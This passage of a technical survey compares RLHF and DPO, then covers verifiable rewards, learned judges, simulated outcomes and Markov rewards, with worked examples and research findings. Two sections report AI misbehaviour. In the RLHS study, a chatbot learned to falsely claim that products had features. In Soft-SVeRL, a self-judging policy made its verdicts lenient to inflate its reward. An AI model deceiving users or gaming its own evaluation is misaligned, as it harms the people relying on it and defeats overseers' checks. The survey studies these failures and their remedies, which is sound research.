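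One small example covers all four combinations. It uses the same one-weight policy as before, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, but the true rewards are now 1, 1 and 0. In the restricted reward class, y₃ always scores halfway between y₁ and y₂, which matches the policy's limitation. With β = 0.1, the regularised values are as follows.

| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO |
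|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The reference policy has a value of 0.667, so every entry of 0.667 means that training achieved nothing.

When both classes are adequate, RLHF recovers the true reward and then its optimum, π*. DPO's likelihood is also highest at π*, because the implicit reward of π* matches every choice rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods diverge when the reference policy strongly favours worse responses. In that case π* can still favour the worse response, but it remains the exact optimum of both methods. Their objection is better understood as a warning about π* and about weak gradients during DPO training.

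When the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. RLHF uses the true reward to select the best policy the network can represent, and DPO can only produce a policy from the same class.

In the example, people choose y₁ over y₃ exactly as often as they choose y₂ over y₃. The y₁ comparisons push θ up and the y₂ comparisons push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at θ = 0 however good y₁ and y₂ are. RLHF can do better by moving θ near 10 or, equally well, near −10. Either choice puts almost all the probability on one good response and almost none on y₃. RLHF's value is 0.890 instead of 0.959 because it gives up the other good response. This move helps only if the reward of the good responses exceeds 3β. For smaller rewards, the penalty outweighs the benefit, and both methods stay at the reference policy.

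When the reward class is too small, DPO is at least as good as RLHF, because it can reach π* and no policy has a higher regularised value. In the example, the same conflict now occurs in the reward model. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, and a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged. DPO fits the unrestricted policy to the choices and recovers π*. As with the linear bounds of Nika and colleagues, the advantage depends on the policy class containing what the reward class omits.

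When both classes are too small, the two methods again end at the same policy if the reward class equals the implicit reward class. If one class contains the other, either method can perform better.

The larger class often gives the better result, but not always. Suppose the reward class contains a single function, with scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, leaving nothing to learn from the data. RLHF reaches a value of 0.729 in the example, compared with 0.667 for DPO. The function is wrong about y₂, but it happens to break the tie that keeps DPO at 0.667. In the opposite case, Shi and colleagues add one function, with scores of 2, 2 and 0, to the restricted reward class. This function exaggerates the rewards but ranks the responses correctly. RLHF selects it and reaches 0.890, while DPO stays at 0.667.

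RLHF can also do worse than DPO when it has the larger reward class. In a constructed example, RLHF fits the choices better, but its exaggerated scores make it move too far from the reference policy. The loss is tiny, about five millionths, so the example matters mainly as proof that a reward with a higher likelihood need not lead to a policy with a higher value.

### When fresh comparisons help DPO

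In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a learned reward model labelled the new pairs for online DPO. Shi and colleagues instead assume that the new labels follow the true preferences, so online DPO receives information that was not available to a reward model trained on the original pairs.

Two gradients show why this could help. For a pair of responses, let Δr be the true reward gap, Δr̂ the gap in the policy's implicit reward, and g the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. The regularised value increases fastest in the direction

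½ E[ g (Δr − Δr̂) ], averaged over pairs from the current policy.

DPO moves in the direction

β E[ g ( σ(Δr) − σ(Δr̂) ) ], averaged over the pairs that people compared.

DPO therefore differs in where the pairs come from and in applying the sigmoid to each gap. Sampling from the current policy removes the first difference. PILAF, a sampling scheme, also removes most of the second. It draws pairs with probability proportional to π(y₁)π(y₂)/σ′(Δr̂), which favours pairs where the sigmoid is flat. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with this scheme approximately follows the gradient of the regularised value. The approximation gets worse when rewards are large or when the implicit reward fits them badly, as it does under misspecification.

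In one construction, online DPO helps a great deal. The true rewards of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and both classes have the usual restriction with θ capped at 2. RLHF and offline DPO both stop at about θ = 0.76, with a regularised value of 15.6, because of the comparison between y₂ and y₃. People nearly always choose y₂, but any positive θ predicts a preference for y₃. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so y₂ and y₃ become rarer as y₁ becomes more likely, and their comparison loses its influence. Online DPO therefore reaches θ = 2 and a value of 20.3.

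The gain comes from the new comparisons, so RLHF could get it too. Because the classes match, a developer who kept refitting the reward model to true preferences on fresh responses would end up with the same policy.

In another construction, fresh comparisons do not help. The rewards are 12, 12 and 0, β is again 1, the cap is the same, and the reward class is unrestricted. RLHF picks one of the good responses and reaches a value of 9.9. Online DPO with PILAF returns to θ = 0, where the value is 8. Shi and colleagues conclude that even a sophisticated sampler may not make up for a policy class that is too small.

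That result depends on the rewards and β. With a reward gap of 12, the sigmoid makes people's choices almost certain, so they contain almost no information about the gap's size. Near θ = 0, online DPO moves away from the reference policy if tanh(r/2) exceeds 1.5β, where r is the reward of the two good responses. No reward satisfies this at β = 1, because tanh never exceeds 1. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the condition holds easily. After a small nudge away from θ = 0, online DPO then ends close to RLHF's policy, at θ near 10, while offline DPO stays at θ = 0.

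### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. They used an existing harmlessness model of the same size as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 others, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

In the experiments, RLHF with an adequate reward class used the true reward. With a restricted reward class, it used a trained reward model in which only the scoring layer and the last block could change. The policy class was restricted by freezing the first half of the network's blocks. The DPO runs were online.

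| Reward model | Policy network | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Fully trainable | RLHF, by more as the rewards get larger |
| True reward | First half frozen | RLHF |
| Mostly frozen | Fully trainable | Online DPO |
| Mostly frozen | First half frozen | Online DPO |

For the first row, the researchers multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. With exact optimisation the two methods should tie, so the growing gap reflects the error in online DPO's approximation of the value gradient. The middle two rows match the theory. Either result in the last row would have been consistent with it. RLHF did worse there, which they attribute to their weak reward model.

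The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward class's size very well. The restricted reward model learned from 9,000 comparisons in the dataset, whereas online DPO used exact preference probabilities computed from the true reward. Limited data, or disagreement between the dataset's labels and the harmlessness model, could explain part of online DPO's advantage. A cleaner test would be to train a fully trainable reward model on the same 9,000 comparisons and measure how much of the gap remained.

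The labels "adequate" and "restricted" are also relative for the policy, since nobody knows whether a fully trainable GPT-2 Large can represent π*. For the second stage of RLHF, the researchers used a regression on pairs of responses instead of PPO because it was more stable. They acknowledge that limited computing power kept the models small, and they point to larger studies that found the same pattern, in which RLHF tended to win with a good reward model and DPO with a weak one. Those studies did not vary the two classes separately.

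### A small reward model for a large policy

Developers sometimes make the reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. This difference in size does not by itself show that the reward class is a small part of the implicit reward class, though Shi and colleagues assume that it is in part of their analysis.

If the assumption holds, the small reward model has no guaranteed advantage when comparisons are unlimited. If its class contains the true reward, so does the implicit reward class, and both methods reach π*. If only the implicit reward class contains the true reward, DPO is at least as good. If neither does, RLHF may do better, but perhaps only by luck, as in the example with a single reward function. The small model can have a reliable advantage only if it needs fewer comparisons.

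But the number of weights does not determine which class contains the other. The reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the policy has to encode the soft Q-function. A network with 6 billion parameters might therefore represent a reward whose optimal policy cannot be represented by a network with 175 billion. RLHF would then be at least as good as DPO even with unlimited comparisons. Shi and colleagues use this to explain why small reward models often work acceptably while small policies do not.

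Which description is right depends on the task, since a small model seems to be enough for judging summaries but perhaps not mathematical answers. A developer can check by training a larger reward model on the same comparisons. If the larger model predicts held-out choices no better than the small one, size is probably not what limits the small model on responses of that kind. This check is informative only if the held-out pairs resemble what the trained policy will produce.

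## Rewards computed by a checker or a simulator

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can judge the response, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the second stage of RLHF but replaces the fitted reward with a checker that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward class then contains a single function, so there is nothing to fit. But the reward depends on the response only through the outcome of the check. Similarly, a reward computed by a simulator depends on the response only through its predicted consequences.

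### The optimum for a pass/fail reward

Let p be the reference policy's pass rate on a prompt. The closed form gives the passing responses a total weight of p exp(1/β) and the failing ones 1 − p, so the optimal policy's pass rate p* satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

Suppose 20% of responses pass and β = 0.5. The odds of passing start at 0.25, and multiplying them by e² (about 7.39) gives 1.85, which is a pass rate of 65%. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so a correct proof that was twice as likely as another correct proof remains twice as likely.

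As β goes to zero, the pass rate goes to 100% on every prompt where p is positive. The policy approaches the one a developer would get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding the failures. Its KL divergence from the reference approaches log(1/p), which is 1.6 for a pass rate of 20%. If p is zero, all responses get the same reward and the policy does not change at any β.

With the checker, varying β therefore produces only a single curve of policies, from the reference policy to this limit. Policies on the curve can still succeed often even if the reference policy almost never does. A β of 1/ln(10³⁰), or about 0.014, raises a pass rate of one in 10³⁰ to 50%.

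Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a similar optimum for GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the previous policy's pass rate was p, the division widens the gap between a pass and a fail from 1 to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is at least 2. In the 20% example the gap is 2.5, so one exact round multiplies the odds by e⁵ and gives a pass rate of 97% instead of 65%. The passing responses still keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions and with a positive reference pass rate, repeated rounds converge to a pass rate above the reference policy's.

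### Training without the penalty

Many RLVR developers drop the KL penalty. Every policy that always passes the check is then optimal, including one that repeats a single answer, and the training procedure determines which of these policies the model learns.

Take a policy with one adjustable score per response, which gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It starts with two correct proofs, at 10% and 5%, and one wrong answer at 85%. Gradient ascent on the pass rate J changes each score at the rate π(y)(r(y) − J). The log of the ratio between the two proofs therefore grows at the rate

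(π₁ − π₂)(1 − J).

The proof that starts out more likely gains faster. The ratio rises from 2 to 1 at the start to about 7 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 22 to 1 at 99%. If training continues indefinitely, the less likely proof disappears. This happens with exact gradients, and random sampling can make it worse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, attribute the collapse to the optimisation process instead. The example supports them, since the pass rate is the same whether the policy uses one proof or both,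 and only gradient ascent makes it favour one.

They also measured the effect on problems such as graph colouring, where a program can tell solutions apart. Their measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. After RLVR on Qwen2.5-3B, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training objectives and five kinds of task. The model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after one of the training methods. Storing one example of each solution found, and rehearsing each example equally often, raised both accuracy and variety.

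OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also showed little variety. All 1,024 of its attempts to colour graphs at one difficulty level were correct, but eight attempts at the same graph gave only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. The test did not measure the model before training, so it cannot show that RLVR was the cause.

### Solutions the base model could not produce

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with pass rate p. The KL-regularised optimum raises every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, so it raises pass@k for every k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than its base model at large k, training has not reached that optimum on the problems in question.

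*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In the researchers' own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

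Those runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. At that β, the exact optimum would almost always pass on any problem with even a tiny reference pass rate, so the drop must come from how training proceeds.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can do. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's responses, although that test used only two problems. By contrast, training the base model to imitate a stronger model raised its performance at every k.

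One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and on this measure RLVR helps at every k. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K school math problems that each model solved, the base model gave valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

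Later studies found some expansion:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing.
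- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret this as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly everything.

The gains at large k seem small overall. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count of the problems that only the trained model could solve in up to 1,024 attempts. These were 0–1% of the problems in AIME 2024 and MATH500, two mathematics benchmarks.

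Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A base model with a pass rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, yet at β = 0.1 the exact optimum passes 96% of the time. Training that reached this optimum would seem to create an ability when it had only amplified a rare success, and no finite number of failures can show that the original pass rate was zero.

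In practice, training is more likely to fail because it never samples a success. If the pass rate is one in 1,000 and each prompt gets eight responses, only 0.8% of these groups of eight contain a success. When every response fails, all the rewards are equal and the prompt provides no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes a curriculum to overcome this problem.

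ProRL is a method for longer training runs. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one, because the accumulated KL penalty otherwise stalls training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the claim that ProRL solved problems that extensive sampling from the base model could not. With exact optimisation, n rounds at the same β multiply the odds of passing by exp(n/β), just as a single round at β/n would, so resetting the reference cannot reach any policy that a smaller β could not. It can still help training find such a policy, because each round makes successes more common in the samples for the next.

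### Learned and soft checkers

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a language model as the judge. This widens the reward class to every judgement the model could learn to make and reintroduces fitting error.

How much harm an error does depends on whether it repeats. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of right responses and b of wrong ones. If its errors are random, so that a second verdict on the same response might differ, the average reward is a for right responses and b for wrong ones. The odds of a right response are then multiplied by exp((a−b)/β) instead of exp(1/β), and a smaller β can make up the difference. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong responses, training favours them as much as the right ones. As β goes to zero, the share of right responses approaches

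pa / ( pa + (1−p)b ),

where p is the reference policy's share.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers. The paper used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to judge whether whole responses followed their instructions. The model accepted 47.7% of the responses that did and 33.8% of those that did not. Suppose the reference policy is right 20% of the time. With purely random errors, the optimum at β = 0.1 is right 50% of the time, and a smaller β would raise this. With purely repeated errors, the optimum cannot be right more than 26% of the time at any β.

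To address this, they split each instruction into a checklist and reward the fraction of items that the judge accepts. When judging single items, the same judge accepted 87.3% of those the response satisfied and 28.3% of those it did not. Averaging over items also reduces random error. But partial credit weakens the incentive to satisfy every requirement. With five items and β = 0.1, the probability of a complete response relative to one that misses a single item increases by a factor of e², or 7.4. Under a pass/fail reward, the factor would be about 22,000.

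Dash and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check exactly. Training with generated checklists and a 120-billion-parameter judge raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 73.9% to 85.0%, compared with 88.9% for training with the exact checker. In shorter runs, they separated the error due to the checklists from the error due to the judge. Generated checklists gave 84.0%, checklists of the true requirements gave 86.6%, and the exact checker gave 87.2%. Most of the gap therefore came from the generated checklists rather than the judge.

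When the policy judged its own responses, its score fell to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The same weights produce the response and the verdict, so training can raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. With labelled examples for the judge, repeated votes, and a penalty on suspicious approvals, self-judging reached 77.0%, only about three points above the starting score.

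A learned judge can be better than a crude rule, which may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that model-based checkers beat a rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks.

Another soft checker uses the probability the model gives a reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note that this equals the average pass/fail reward for matching the reference, with less random variation. This reward fails on long answers, where an exact match is almost impossible. If one line of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and another gives it 10⁻²⁰, the two rewards are practically the same, although their natural logarithms differ by about 23.

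In their experiments, log-probability rewards were the only kind that worked on both short and long answers. But on long answers, training with them only matched ordinary supervised training, and the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning. A reward based on a reference answer may also give no credit to an equally good answer in different words.

### Rewards from simulated outcomes

For advice, the quality of a response often depends on what happens after someone follows it. A simulator can predict those consequences. Let S(o|x,y) be its probability of outcome o after response y, and let u(o) be the utility of that outcome. The reward is the expected utility,

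r(x,y) = Σ_o S(o|x,y) u(o).

When the simulator is fixed and u can vary, this is a linear reward class. Its features are the simulated outcome probabilities, and its weights are the utilities. A pass/fail checker is the special case with two outcomes and no uncertainty.

If two responses lead to the same simulated outcomes, every u gives them the same reward, so training keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same. Suppose a shopping assistant can recommend either of two televisions with the same price and resolution, one of which breaks after a year. A simulator that predicts only price and resolution gives both recommendations the same outcome. Training then cannot favour the durable television, however much people value durability.

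A simulator can also predict the outcomes it does include wrongly. If P is the true distribution of outcomes, the reward is off by

Σ_o [ S(o|x,y) − P(o|x,y) ] u(o).

Every reward in the class uses the same S, so changing u can offset this error only by misstating how much people value some outcome. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the probability S gives to any set of outcomes is within 10 percentage points of the true one, the reward is off by at most 0.1. The squared-error bound of Wu and colleagues limits the resulting loss of regularised value to 0.01/β, which is 0.1 when β = 0.1.

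### Immediate ratings and hindsight

A person who rates advice before acting on it also predicts outcomes. The rating follows the same formula, with the rater's beliefs in place of S. But the response shapes those beliefs, so the policy can earn a high rating by making the rater too optimistic.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which the rater judges a conversation only after a simulated user has decided what to do and a language model has simulated the result. In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a user choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, the rater and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

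The researchers scored the user's decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1.

When Llama-2-7B was trained with PPO on immediate ratings from simulated users, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average rating reached 0.97, but the true utility of the users' decisions fell to −0.71, far worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true utility rose to 0.18.

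Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO on the simulated feedback. After deciding, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement and could then keep or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
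| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot that had learned to mislead simulated users also misled real users, who gave it nearly the same immediate ratings as the honest chatbot. Replacing the simulated raters with people therefore might not have fixed the problem.

The study tested hindsight only on outcomes the simulator covered. Participants did not receive or use a product, and the utility score counted only the required feature and the price, so the study could not have detected harm from something the simulator left out, such as poor durability.

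Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. Using one removes the reward for misleading the rater about the outcome, but the chatbot still influences what the user buys. If the simulator overrates a product, steering users towards it earns too much reward, even when everything the chatbot says is true. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12, a difference not much larger than the reported uncertainty.

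Their theorem covers how far ahead the rater can see but has no term for simulator error. If each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before and is worth between 0 and 1, the steps beyond the first ten could still change the comparison between two responses by up to 3.1. The steps beyond the first 50 could change it by at most about 0.05. The shopping task avoids this difficulty because one fact mostly determines the outcome, but it may take years to learn whether advice about a career or a medical treatment was good.

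## Rewards that depend only on the current state and action

The rewards considered so far score a whole response. In games and robotics, reinforcement learning usually scores each step, based only on the agent's current state and action. This adds a new restriction to the reward class, since the reward cannot depend on what happened earlier.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

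R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + …,

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, or in some versions on the next state as well.

Markov rewards form a linear class. Let ρ_π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The value of π is then

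Σ ρ_π(s,a) R(s,a).

The features are discounted counts of state–action pairs, and the weights are the rewards. The order of the pairs affects these counts only through the discount.

### Tasks with no Markov reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can capture. They considered deterministic policies, measured value from a fixed start state, and defined three kinds of task:

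- a set of acceptable policies, which must all tie for the highest value
- a partial ordering of policies by value
- a partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by discounted reward

They proved that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward, and one example covers all three kinds. An agent has two states and two actions, and it should take a different action in each state. Suppose it passes through both states whatever it does. A policy's value is then the sum of one number for its action in the first state and another for its action in the second.

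The policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If 12 beats 11, action 2 must earn more than action 1 in the second state. If 21 beats 22, action 1 must earn more than action 2 in that state, so no reward can satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues add that this remains true whatever the discount or transition probabilities.

They also tried a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Under the strict criterion, no reward captures the task "anything except action 2 in both states". Policy 11 must tie with both 12 and 21, so the two actions tie in each state and 22 ties as well. Under the looser criterion, a reward of 1 for action 1 in each state is enough. The task of taking different actions in the two states fails under both criteria.

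### Always going in the same direction

Another example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

Suppose the state is the agent's cell, the agent may start in any cell, and some Markov reward makes all four single-direction policies optimal. Each of the four moves is then optimal in every cell, so a policy that goes right in some cells and up in others is also optimal, although its path zigzags. On a 3×3 grid, all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies would be optimal.

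Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when each state has a non-empty list of permitted actions and the set consists of every policy that uses only permitted actions. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a reward share the same action values, so the permitted actions in each state are those with the highest value. The rule assumes that every state affects the policy's value.

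Adding information to the state solves the grid problem. If the state also records the last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move makes only straight paths optimal. The cell alone can be enough if the agent always starts in the same cell, away from the walls. The reward can then be 1 for moving right in the cells directly to the right of the start, for moving up in the cells directly above it, and so on, so that only the four straight paths earn the maximum. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the task would still count as impossible, because a policy that turns only in cells the agent never visits earns just as much.

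### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Since value is linear in the reward, Abel and colleagues can search for a suitable reward by linear programming. For a set of acceptable policies, their algorithm has four steps:

1. List the neighbours of the set, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted counts ρ_π for all acceptable policies and neighbours.
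3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values and to beat every neighbour by at least ε.
4. Find the reward that makes ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return that reward; otherwise, report that none exists.

The rewards need a cap, because doubling them all would double ε.

Checking only the neighbours saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without lowering its value at any step. Such a path from an unacceptable policy into the acceptable set must pass through a neighbour, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

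The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, as with a pass/fail check, deciding whether any reward function fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a standard logic problem, with pairs of outcomes as the true-or-false variables and lotteries over three outcomes as the clauses.

One experiment used 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Most settings had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that captured them. The share that could be captured fell as the sets grew larger and the policies in them more varied. More sets could be captured under the looser criterion than under the strict one. Random sets may not resemble tasks that people want done, so these shares do not indicate how often the problem arises in practice.

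Another experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe move at right angles and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward the algorithm found, a standard learning method soon learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

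A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose the agent should take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so this policy ends up staying in A. In a second environment, the effects are swapped, and the same policy ends up staying in B. A reward that depends only on the state can capture the task in either environment but not in both. A reward that also depends on the action can capture it in both by giving 1 for each wanted action.

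### Several objectives, risk and what could happen

For any deterministic policy, a reward given only for its actions makes it the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate therefore prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Skalse and Abate apply this test to three families of tasks.

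The first family combines several rewards into one ranking of policies. There is a proof that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. This excludes strict priorities, thresholds and, except in trivial cases, ranking policies by their worst score. Suppose one policy scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 1, and a third averages 0.5 on both. Judged by the worst score, the third policy is the best. Under any weighted sum, its value is the average of the other two, so it cannot beat both.

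A risk-averse person may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists explain such choices by applying a curved function, such as the square root, to the total. Under a square root, the first unit earned adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. A Markov reward cannot reproduce this in general, because it gives the same amount for the same action in the same state, whatever was earned earlier. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories identically, their totals differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

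The third family, called modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do. For example, "always be able to return to the start" does not require the agent to return. For any known environment, a developer can write an equivalent Markov reward by working out which states allow a return. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on the environment.

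### What carries over to language models

Writing text is also a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Each state therefore contains its whole history.

In this setting, the Markov restriction excludes no response-level reward. Any r(x,y) becomes a Markov reward if the last token receives r(x,y), every other token receives 0, and there is no discount. The two-action task also becomes easy, because the state before the second token includes the first, so a reward of 1 for "ab" and "ba" and 0 for "aa" and "bb" is Markov.

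Risk aversion is no longer an obstacle either, since any function of a response's total score is another response-level reward. Skalse and Abate mention this exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. They give it little weight because building the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not transfer to a different environment. In text generation, however, the developer knows the transition rule exactly, and it is the same for every prompt.

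Their result on several objectives still applies to averages across responses. A developer can score each response by the lower of its helpfulness and its safety. But expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it cannot rank policies by the lower of their average helpfulness and average safety.

The restriction matters again when the reward depends on only part of the history. Suppose a conversation has two replies, and a reward model scores each one separately. People like American and British spelling equally, but want both replies to use the same one. Consistent conversations are worth 0.22 more than inconsistent ones, and β = 0.1. The reference policy picks one of the two spellings at random for each reply, and its choice does not affect what the user writes.

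With a separate score for each reply, the closed-form optimum multiplies the reference probability of a conversation by one factor per reply. The ratio

π(both American) π(both British) / [ π(American, British) π(British, American) ]

therefore keeps its reference value, which is 1 here. Training can make the conversations more consistent only by favouring one spelling everywhere.

| Policy | Both American | One of each | Both British | Consistent |
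|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Best reachable with separate scores | 56% | 38% | 6% | 63% |
| Optimum with a score for the whole conversation | 45% | 10% | 45% | 90% |

The policy in the middle row could just as well favour British spelling. Its regularised value is higher than the reference policy's by only about a fortieth of the gain available from scoring whole conversations.

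### Random policies as unique optima

As Skalse and Abate point out, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If the three moves have equal rewards, every policy is optimal. Otherwise, every optimal policy avoids the worse moves.

The KL penalty changes this, because every policy other than the closed-form optimum has a strictly lower regularised value. Suppose the reference policy plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, and β = 0.1. By the reachability test, playing each move with equal probability is optimal when the reward for scissors is β log 6 = 0.18 higher than for rock and β log 3 = 0.11 higher than for paper. Always playing any single move then gives a regularised value 0.11 below the optimum.

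For the same reason, two acceptable policies can no longer tie for the highest value, as they can under plain reward maximisation.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

RLHF infers a reward from comparisons, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers one from behaviour, which requires a model of how people's rewards lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) studied three common models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The optimality model assumes that people take only optimal actions. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Under maximal causal entropy, people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the resulting policy is a multi-step version of the KL-regularised optimum with a uniform reference policy.

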